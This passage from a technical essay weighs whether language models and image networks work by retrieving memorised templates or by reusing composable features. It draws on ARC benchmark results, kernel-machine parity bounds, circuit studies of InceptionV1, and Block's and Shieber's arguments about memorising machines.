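In another version, also from 2026, the stored unit is a circuit, a short sequence of operations inside the network. The number of layers limits how many operations a circuit can perform in sequence. A model would hold far more circuits than a layer has units, because circuits overlap in superposition. The model can chain circuits because each one's output can be used as input by others. In support, advocates point out that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to design a better one.

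The stored unit here is smaller and more general than Ruthenis's solved problem, and harder to distinguish from the parts that the feature account describes. A logic gate performs only one simple operation, but engineers can build any digital computer from gates. Similarly, if a model can chain its circuits freely, the shallowness of each circuit places little limit on what the chain can compute. The proposal is a distinct form of the retrieval account only if something restricts the chaining, for instance if the model picks the next circuit from superficial cues. It leaves open how much changes when a model writes out long intermediate reasoning, which lets it take many more steps than it has layers.

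### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The design of language models gives some technical support to the comparison with databases. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward layers then process each position on its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), proposed interpreting the feed-forward layers as a memory.

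The interpretation starts from the formula for a feed-forward layer. Leaving out some constants, it is

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the representation of the text so far, and the sum runs over the layer's hidden units. Each unit has incoming weights kᵢ, called its key, and outgoing weights vᵢ, called its value. The layer takes the dot product of x with each key. The function f turns negative results into zero, or nearly so, and leaves large positive ones roughly unchanged. The layer then multiplies each unit's value by the output of f, which measures how strongly the key matches x, and adds up the results. For example, a unit whose key matches text about television can have a value that makes words such as "episode" more likely to come next.

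Geva and colleagues found that individual keys respond to patterns that people can recognise in training text. In the lower layers these tend to be surface patterns, such as phrases that end in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often involve meaning, such as a shared topic. The values, particularly in the upper layers, give more weight to words that are likely to come next.

Whether this supports retrieval depends on what the keys match. A key that responds to one training passage would be a stored example, but a key that responds to thousands of passages about television is a feature detector, as are most of the keys that Geva and colleagues describe. A feed-forward layer also differs from a lookup table, which normally returns a single entry, because it adds up the contributions of many units and passes the result to further layers. And the formula applies to any network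 with one hidden layer, even one with random weights, so fitting the formula isn't evidence that a network has memorised anything.

### Language models with a nearest-neighbour lookup

Researchers have also attached a literal store of examples to a language model. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a large body of text and saved one entry for every position. Each entry pairs the model's representation of the preceding text with the token that actually came next. When the combined system has to predict a token, it finds the saved representations nearest to the current one and uses their next tokens as evidence:

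p(w) = λ pₙₙ(w) + (1 − λ) pₗₘ(w)

Here pₗₘ is the language model's own probability for token w, pₙₙ is the probability the neighbours give w, and λ sets how much the neighbours count. A neighbour's weight falls exponentially with its distance. Suppose the three nearest entries are at distances 1, 1 and 2, and their next tokens are "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon". The weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so the neighbours give "Paris" a probability of 0.736 / 0.871, or 84 per cent. If the model alone gives "Paris" 20 per cent and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 36 per cent.

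The neighbours' part of this system is the exemplar model almost exactly, except that it measures distances between learned representations.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the lookup improved next-token prediction without further training, especially for rare patterns such as facts. It helped even when the store held only the network's own training text. This shows that similarity to stored text is useful for prediction, but it also suggests that the weights do not already contain an equally good searchable copy of that text, since a second copy would then have added little.

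The method does much less for reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that the lookup helps when recognising a pattern in the input is enough to determine the output, but not when an answer depends on combining several pieces of information. Even perfect retrieval often failed to produce the right answer. The classroom problem shows why this might happen. Its nearest neighbours in a store of text would be other problems about shares of a class, followed by answers calculated from different numbers. Solving the problem requires arithmetic with 30, one-fifth, one-third and one-tenth. Chollet's programs with slots would do this, but a store of text doesn't contain them in a form that a lookup can run.

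### Chollet's test of novelty

Chollet designed a benchmark, ARC, on which memorised programs should be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The person or system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each has a rule of its own. In the interview with Patel, Chollet said that ordinary people score about 85 per cent on average.

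Patel suggested that language models might do badly only because they receive the grids as strings of symbols. Chollet answered that a model trained on some of the puzzles does well on small variations of them, so it can read the grids and represent the rules. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. A high score alone would not be enough, since a developer could make the test familiar by training a model on millions of similar puzzles.

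Chollet had already seen one partial exception. A team led by Jack Cole scored 35 per cent with a small language model trained on millions of artificially generated puzzles. The team also briefly retrained the model on each test puzzle before asking for an answer. Chollet said that the same approach scored 1 or 2 per cent without this step. This suggests that training on many similar puzzles helped little unless the model could also adapt to the new one.

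ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* in 2024. It reports scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024, although models had become far larger. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing.

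Chollet still described language models as stores of programs that work by "memorize, fetch, apply", and argued that o3 adds the ability to recombine the stored programs. He guessed that o3 searches among possible chains of thought (written sequences of reasoning steps), with another model evaluating which ones look promising. Each chain would then act as a new program written for the puzzle at hand. He said this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

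A simpler explanation is that a single network, trained to write long chains of thought and using no separate search procedure, could have produced the published figures. The cheaper run made six attempts at each puzzle, used 33.5 million tokens in total and scored 75.7 per cent. The expensive run made 1,024 attempts and used 5.7 billion tokens. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the higher score came from more attempts and not from longer ones. It is also unclear how much of the result came from practice, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later released a different version of o3.

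### Interactive games and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of passive fluid intelligence and the third as a test of adapting on the fly, so scores on different versions shouldn't be treated as one series.

The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can keep from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI used similar settings in its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

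| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Score tripled in OpenAI's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The May results are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the score of 7.8 per cent is from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a post, Chollet gave the lower score as 66 per cent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the published table as the primary record. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported a score of 100 per cent for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.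 This press figure belongs in neither column unless the harness is known.

In the Standard harness alone, the best score in the table rose from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent in about four months, but those scores come from different models with different training. Comparing the two harnesses is more controlled, because they test the same model with the same weights. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the other. Any programs or templates in its weights were the same both times, so the gap must come from what it could retain and use from the game in progress.

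The scores at different effort settings cast some doubt on the idea that longer deliberation explains the results. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning effort set to none, 17.5 per cent at low effort and 54.8 per cent at high effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, which let the model keep its earlier work, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, so the amount of reasoning before each move hardly mattered. Even with effort set to none, however, the model was still acting and observing over many turns rather than answering in one step.

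Astra also needed few actions. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at the highest effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a comment published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this effectively human parity. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The result rules out the crudest kind of retrieval, in which a model tries stored strategies in the game until one works, although a model could still try them out in its hidden reasoning.

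Astra's notes give some idea of what it did instead. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned series of changes to the game's mechanisms. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and patrol movement, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra could test these programs by running them, whereas Chollet had worried that o3's programs could not be tested this way because they were written in ordinary language.

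Other developers use the same approach with much smaller models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems to Tufa Labs, whose small language model plays by writing and running Python code, acting, and looking at the result.

### What Chollet's exemption leaves open

Chollet exempted systems that build programs at test time, so these scores don't contradict his claim about a fixed model that answers directly. The exemption predates o3's success. He had already described building programs on the spot as the missing ability and praised Cole's method for adapting to each puzzle. But the exemption now covers much of what current models do, so his claim about language models in general has narrowed to one about a single pass through the network, or perhaps a short answer without intermediate steps.

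Patel had said in the interview that supporters of larger models expect deliberation at test time to be a fairly simple addition to what a large model has already learned. Chollet replied that this ability is "everything". If o3 does use a separate search procedure, the network supplies the programs and the search combines them. When a network writes its own chain of thought, the same weights do both. A supporter of retrieval can answer that the model has also stored templates for combining things, such as "build a map, then plan a route, then check the prediction". But these templates would be very abstract, and applying them to contents that had never occurred together would itself be compositional reuse.

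ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The gap Chollet identified in 2024 matters more to the dispute about retrieval, because a score does not distinguish a new game that requires a new combination of ideas from one that is a variation on games a developer generated for training.

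## The case for reusable features

The simplest argument for features comes from counting. Suppose a network has n detectors, each either on or off. One detector divides the inputs into two groups, and each further detector can split every group in two, so n detectors can distinguish up to 2ⁿ groups. Twenty detectors can distinguish about a million. A system that assigns each input to the closest of n templates can distinguish only n groups, so it would need about a million templates to match twenty detectors.

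The counting argument favours features only when the answer depends on them in some regular way, as the arbitrary names of the coloured objects do not. Templates also do better if the system uses the input's similarity to all of them instead of picking the closest. A list of n graded similarities can distinguish far more than n inputs, just as the distances to three known landmarks fix any position on a map. The templates then work as features, so the counting argument applies to templates whose influence is local, meaning that it fades quickly with distance.

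### Functions that vary often

In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) asked how many training examples a kernel machine needs when its similarity measure is local. They mainly studied the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how far an example's influence extends. The machine adds a constant to a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, then chooses one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative.

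The output of a machine with k examples can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line through the input space. If the correct class alternates 1,000 times along some line, like black and white stripes, the machine needs at least 500 examples. A short rule such as "odd-numbered stripes are black" covers any number of stripes. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues proved that methods that spread labels from labelled examples to their neighbours can't produce more separate regions than they have labelled examples. This is an exact version of the template half of the counting argument.

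The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For a wide class of methods that average over neighbours, if n examples achieve a given accuracy in one dimension, achieving it in d dimensions takes roughly n^((4+d)/5) examples. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, ten dimensions require about 400,000. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It is milder when the data vary in only a few ways, even if each input consists of many numbers.

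Bengio and colleagues' clearest example is parity. A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd parity otherwise. Changing any bit changes the parity, so an input's closest neighbours all belong to the other class. The squared distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ, so each mismatch multiplies their Gaussian similarity by the same factor, as in Medin and Schaffer's rule. With three bits and a factor of 0.30, the eight possible inputs have the following similarities to 000.

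| Bits that differ from 000 | Inputs | Parity | Similarity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | Even | 1 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | Odd | 0.30 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | Even | 0.09 |
| 3 | 111 | Odd | 0.027 |

Suppose an exemplar model has stored seven of the eight inputs, all except 000. The even inputs contribute 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, and the odd ones contribute 3 × 0.30 + 0.027 = 0.927, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.27 / 1.197, or 23 per cent. The same happens whichever input is missing. Kernel machines that learn their coefficients can also fail this way. With some training set sizes, they fit the training inputs perfectly but give roughly the opposite of parity on new ones.

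A kernel machine can represent three-bit parity by storing the four even inputs, each with a coefficient of 1, and using a constant of −1.1. Its output is then 1.27 − 1.1 = 0.17 for an even input and 0.927 − 1.1 = −0.173 for an odd one. Bengio and colleagues proved that fewer than four examples are never enough, whatever their coefficients. For d bits, the minimum is 2^(d−1) examples, or half of all possible inputs. That is 512 examples for 10 bits and more than 500 million for 30.

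The proof starts with one bit and no constant. Let the examples 0 and 1 have coefficients a and b, and let g be the factor for a mismatch. The output must be positive for 0 and negative for 1, so a + gb > 0 and ga + b < 0. Since g lies between 0 and 1, both conditions hold only if a is positive and b is negative. With more bits, the inputs form pairs that differ only in the last bit. The inputs ending in 0 and the inputs ending in 1 each form a parity problem with one bit fewer. Each pair must therefore meet the same two conditions, with the signs reversed for half of the pairs. Both members of each pair then need non-zero coefficients, so a machine without a constant must store every input. Adding a constant acts like adding a fixed amount to every coefficient, so it can replace examples of one parity but not of both.

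A network that counts the 1s needs far fewer units. For three bits, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be hidden units that switch on when the input contains at least one, two or three 1s. The output 1 − 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 2u₃ is 1 for even parity and −1 for odd. For the input 110, it is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Thirty bits require 30 such units. A Gaussian kernel machine also needs only d + 1 templates if they can lie anywhere, so the huge number of templates comes from requiring each one to be a training input. The bound also assumes that distances are measured between raw inputs, so it would not apply to a learned representation that recorded the number of 1s.

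Parity is weaker evidence that deep networks succeed where kernel machines fail, because a network may be able to represent a function but not learn it. In a harder version of the problem, the network must learn the parity of a secret subset of the bits. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that no new architecture can solve this. If the subset is large, a network that has found most of the relevant bits still does no better than chance, so the training error gives it almost no help in finding the rest.

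### Parts made of parts

Many tasks have more structure than parity. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these consists of edges and curves. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied functions with this kind of structure. One of their examples has eight inputs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

If each input has 10 possible values, a full table of f has 10⁸, or 100 million, entries. But f consists of seven functions with two inputs each. If the intermediate results also have 10 possible values, f can be stored as seven tables of 100 entries each, or 700 entries in total.

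Poggio and colleagues proved a similar result for continuous functions. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate every smooth function of n inputs with an error of at most ε. The smoothness m is the number of times the function can be differentiated. A deep network whose connections match the tree above needs only about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units, because each part has to cover only two dimensions. Ignoring constants, eight inputs with m = 2 and an error of 0.1 require 10,000 units in the shallow network and 70 in the deep one. Kernel machines count as shallow because they have a single layer of template matchers followed by a layer of coefficients.

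These figures are numbers of units, not training examples, and they describe the best possible network of each kind, which training may not find. Some functions built from parts, such as addition, also gain nothing from depth. The counting network above computes parity with one hidden layer and d units, although Poggio and colleagues claim that depth gives an exponential advantage for parity. The older theorem they cite is about shallow circuits of logic gates, which are less powerful than units that can add up all the bits.

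In the theorem, the advantage comes from locality, meaning that each part depends on only a few neighbouring parts. Poggio and colleagues found support for this when they trained two five-layer convolutional networks on small colour photographs. One used the same detectors at every position, as is usual, and the other learned separate detectors for each position. Both did much better than networks of two or five layers in which every unit received input from the whole previous layer.

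Reusing features across tasks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. If 1,000 object classes share the same lower-level detectors, examples of every class help to train those detectors. Poggio and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the gap between training and test error by a factor of up to the square root of the number of classes, or about 30 in this case.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured how many examples networks need to learn such a hierarchy by gradient descent. In their artificial data, called the random hierarchy model, each class label expands into s high-level features, each of those into s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The lowest level is the input, which has d = s^L features. Every class or feature can expand in m ways, called synonyms, which all have the same meaning.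 The expansion rules are random, but no group of features is ambiguous.

With n_c classes, there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs. A deep network needs about n_c × m^L examples to learn the task. The table applies these formulas to eight classes and eight synonyms, with each feature expanding into two.

| Levels | Features in the input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
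| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on two-level tasks. These networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even though they had to meet a more lenient standard than the deep networks. Their error could be up to 70 per cent of the error from guessing, while the deep networks had to get below 10 per cent.

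Deep networks can learn from so few examples because, within any given class, synonymous groups of features appear equally often. A network can therefore detect synonyms from how often each group occurs with each label. With v possible features at each level, the real differences in these frequencies between non-synonymous groups have a relative size of about (m^L / mv)^(−1/2). Random variation in a sample of P examples has a relative size of about (P / n_c mv)^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c × m^L, which is the number of examples deep networks needed in the experiments.

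Cagnetta and colleagues also looked for this process inside the networks by replacing groups of features with synonyms and measuring how much each layer's representation changed. With about the predicted number of training examples, the second layer stopped responding to swaps between low-level synonyms, and later layers stopped responding to swaps between higher-level ones. The networks had learned to treat different inputs as equivalent, much as an exemplar model would if it ignored irrelevant properties.

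Even deep networks whose architecture matched the hierarchy still needed exponentially many examples under lazy training, which keeps their kernel nearly fixed. A fixed kernel had been enough for Calder's easier tasks.

The deep networks that learned features also failed once the researchers removed the statistical link between individual groups of features and the labels. This happened on both two-level and three-level tasks, and the error often stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. The altered tasks, which generalise parity, kept their hierarchical structure. A hierarchy therefore helps a network only if its parts individually give some information about the answer.

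It is uncertain how closely real images resemble this model. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning to sort a standard set of photographs into 10 classes would require between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they had to assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, so the agreement is only a rough check.

### Detectors built from detectors

More direct evidence comes from networks trained on photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units and connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They found that many units respond to recognisable features, and that the weights between them often form understandable procedures, which they call circuits.

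Their most detailed example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly activated one of these units, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. The units responded in the same way to artificial curves on different backgrounds, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.

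The curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection from a simple curve detector to a later one in the same orientation is a five-by-five grid of weights, and its positive weights lie along a curve. The later unit therefore responds most when short pieces of curve occur at those positions. Pieces in the opposite orientation reduce its response. The next layer uses the same curve detectors as inputs for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One detector thus contributes to several others, which is the kind of reuse the feature account requires.

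Olah and colleagues tested their explanation by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade detector behaved much like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later reconstructed the whole curve-detection procedure from InceptionV1's weights as an artificial network. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, a survey of InceptionV1's first five layers showed how they progress from raw pixels to boundaries and simple shapes, and then to eyes and tiny heads.

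Higher layers combine larger parts. One unit detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. It is also a template of sorts, because it matches an arrangement of parts, but it is not a copy of any particular car. Other units can use the same window and wheel detectors.

The circuit for dog heads is more repetitive, though it still reuses some parts. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. A network that could handle reflection in general might need only one pathway, but a convolutional network reuses its detectors across positions, not across mirror images.

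Many units are harder to interpret. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious property in common. In a related case, Olah and colleagues found a clear car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They interpret this as superposition, which lets the network use fewer units as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

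These findings show that a trained image classifier contains reusable features, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them, because Olah and colleagues analysed only a small part of one network in depth. They found curve detectors in several other architectures, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called this evidence for universal features "anecdotal". The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* reports finding curve detectors in every vision model explored in detail, but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether networks in general consist of meaningful features.

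### Fractured and entangled representations

A network might do well at a task even if its features are much less orderly than these. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has several mechanisms for something that one could do. It is entangled if changing one property, such as the hair colour of a person in a picture, also changes others that should be independent, such as the plants in the background. Ideally, a network would have one mechanism for each ability and keep unrelated abilities separate.

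Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's output at every position. Each hidden unit's output can be drawn the same way. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. An algorithm then made random changes to the networks behind the chosen images and occasionally added new units. To make the second network, the researchers converted the first to a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the skull.

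The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units are very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a disorganised patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made one eye wink while the rest of the image stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. They found similar differences for two other images, and the trained network's disorder remained when they switched to standard ReLU units.

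One possible reply is that the trained network has clean features spread across several units. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer's representation, so messy individual units do not rule this out. To address this objection, Kumar and colleagues looked for better directions with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, and changed the weights in random combinations. The trained network still appeared fractured, while the Picbreeder skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

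A different weakness of the comparison is that it doesn't test generalisation to new inputs. The trained network was given the correct colour for every pixel, so it never had to use symmetry to fill in a missing part. The weight changes measure how easily a network can be adapted, and Picbreeder's users had in effect selected for this over many generations by choosing among randomly altered networks. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull itself, and later images inherited it. The result shows that two networks can produce the same output using different features, but judging them by adaptability favours the Picbreeder network.

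The cause may also be the fixed target rather than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used Picbreeder's algorithm to evolve networks towards fixed target images. Those networks had more units and connections than the originals.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for distinguishing outputs from internal structure. Two representations can agree on all observed data but give different results when someone intervenes on part of the process. Fractured representations are among those that agree on the data but not under intervention. This explains why ordinary test scores might not detect them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

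Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape. These failures suggest that a model may learn a procedure for some objects but be unable to apply it to others. A model that relied on stored examples would also be likely to fail in these ways, since pictures of human hands are much more common than pictures of ape hands.

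GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because more data either led the model to form a single procedure for addition or let it cover more cases with separate procedures. The random hierarchy model shows that the first can happen. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their networks conventionally on a fixed target, and with enough examples the networks developed a shared representation for synonyms. InceptionV1 also developed its reusable curve detectors through conventional training. However, Kumar and colleagues are mainly concerned with subjects at the edge of human knowledge, where there may never be enough examples for reusable features to form.

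They propose a more direct test, training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight, and checking whether it begins to represent their symmetry. If it did, training on a single image would largely explain the disorder in the original comparison. If the network instead added separate machinery for each skull, more data would improve its drawings without giving it reusable parts.

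## The objection that a template library is too large to store and search

A system with separate machinery for every case needs more machinery as the number of cases grows. Critics of template accounts argue that language and ordinary scenes contain far too many cases for any library of templates to cover. The system would have to store enough templates, find the right one for each input, and register it to the input by matching their parts. Any one of these tasks can be difficult while the others are easy. An enormous library may be quick to search, and registering even a single template can take a lot of computation.

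### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes purely by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour where one party's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and replies with its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it picks again from the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

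The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply. He wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. For this, the machine only has to be logically possible. Whether a real system could work this way depends on how much it would have to store and search.

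A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, and the library could leave those out. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that about 10³⁰ are grammatical sentences, and he supposes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that 10¹⁵ of those are meaningful. If an hour's conversation consists of 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

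Block suggests several ways to shrink the library. The programmers could arrange it as a tree, with one prepared reply to each sentence from the judge and a branch for everything the judge might say next. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then multiply the branches, which leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰. Holding the test in Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, would reduce the number of 20-word strings from 10⁹⁴ to about 4 × 10⁵⁸. The programmers could also aim only to match a typical person, who gets bored and misreads things, by combining a smaller tree with stock replies triggered by words such as "father". Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the machine is meant to substitute memory for intelligence.

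### How long a memorising machine could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but calculates that it could not physically exist. He measures conversations in bits. English carries only about five bits per word because context makes most continuations unlikely, so each word is equivalent to a choice among 2⁵, or 32, equally likely options rather than 50,000. Twenty words give 2¹⁰⁰ options, or about 10³⁰, the same as Miller's estimate.

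Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the machine must store, so a machine with room for B bits can handle a conversation of only about log₂ B bits. To get a generous value for B, Shieber assumes one bit is stored in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale below which physicists expect storing information to create a black hole. The accessible universe has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, which is enough for about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

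Shieber also cites lower estimates of the universe's capacity, of 10¹²⁰ and 10⁹⁰ bits. At one bit each, all 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words would exceed the limit of 10⁹⁰ but not 10¹²⁰. The choice of limit makes little difference, however, because even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would support a conversation of only 800 words. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his machine's tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limit of 10¹²⁰ follows from the surface area of a region of space, and holds however finely matter can be divided.

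A later calculation in Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for the time signals take to cross the machine. A library that filled the universe could hold replies for 36.6 seconds of conversation, but most of them would be billions of light years from the judge. If every reply has to arrive before the test ends, the maximum falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could hold replies for 5.6 seconds. Doubling the storage adds only one bit to the length of the conversation, or 0.06 seconds of speech. Shieber considers conversations this short too brief to count as a Turing Test.

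Shieber shows that a machine with a partial library is very unlikely to pass repeated tests just because the judge happens to stay within it. If a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible conversations, it has about a 1 in 500 chance of responding sensibly in more than three-quarters of 100 tests, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance over 1,000 tests. These figures assume that the judge is equally likely to choose any possible conversation. Ordinary users return to familiar topics, so a library of common exchanges would do much better with them than with Shieber's judge. Supporters of the retrieval account expect the same of language models.

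Shieber's argument also applies only to exact matching. Block's machine has no response if the judge's sentence differs by even one word from every stored sentence, whereas in the exemplar model each stored item also influences the response to similar ones. To cover 10³⁰ sentences with a trillion templates, each template would have to cover 10¹⁸ sentences. A template with five open slots that each accept any of 4,000 words covers that many. Chollet's solution programs have slots of this kind, so physical limits on storage do not rule them out. Slots reduce the storage needed, but they add the problem of registration, which is deciding which words in the input belong in which slots.

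### One object and many

The storage problem also arises in vision. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) suggest viewing an image network's weights as a "dictionary of templates" for patterns of light and dark. On this view, a network can represent a huge variety of patterns and interpolate between them, but it can't go far beyond the patterns in its training images.

Yuille and Liu consider a computer program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 10³⁹ different images. A person who sees 30 images a second sees only about 10⁹ in a year. Real scenes contain many objects in different arrangements, and each object can be partly hidden in a vast number of ways. Yuille and Liu conclude that no dataset could be large enough to represent such scenes, so researchers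 cannot train or test a network on all the relevant cases.

Yuille and Liu saw early signs of this problem in the networks of the time. One object detector, trained on photographs, scored anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 at finding the same sofa, depending on the viewpoint. In another test, researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and the network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. They think this happened because people are more likely than monkeys to carry guitars, and birds are more common than guitars in a jungle. These failures are evidence about networks from 2018 or earlier, but the counting argument doesn't depend on them.

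The figure of 10³⁹ depends on how much variation one template can tolerate. Two of the thousand camera positions may give almost identical pictures. If three values per setting were enough, one object would need only 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, templates. But a second object with another 13 settings raises the number to 3²⁶, or 2.5 trillion, and a third raises it to 4 × 10¹⁸. Tolerance therefore makes the problem manageable for one object but not for a scene matched as a whole. If the system matches each object separately, two objects need only 3.2 million templates between them, but the system is then using its templates as parts that it can recombine.

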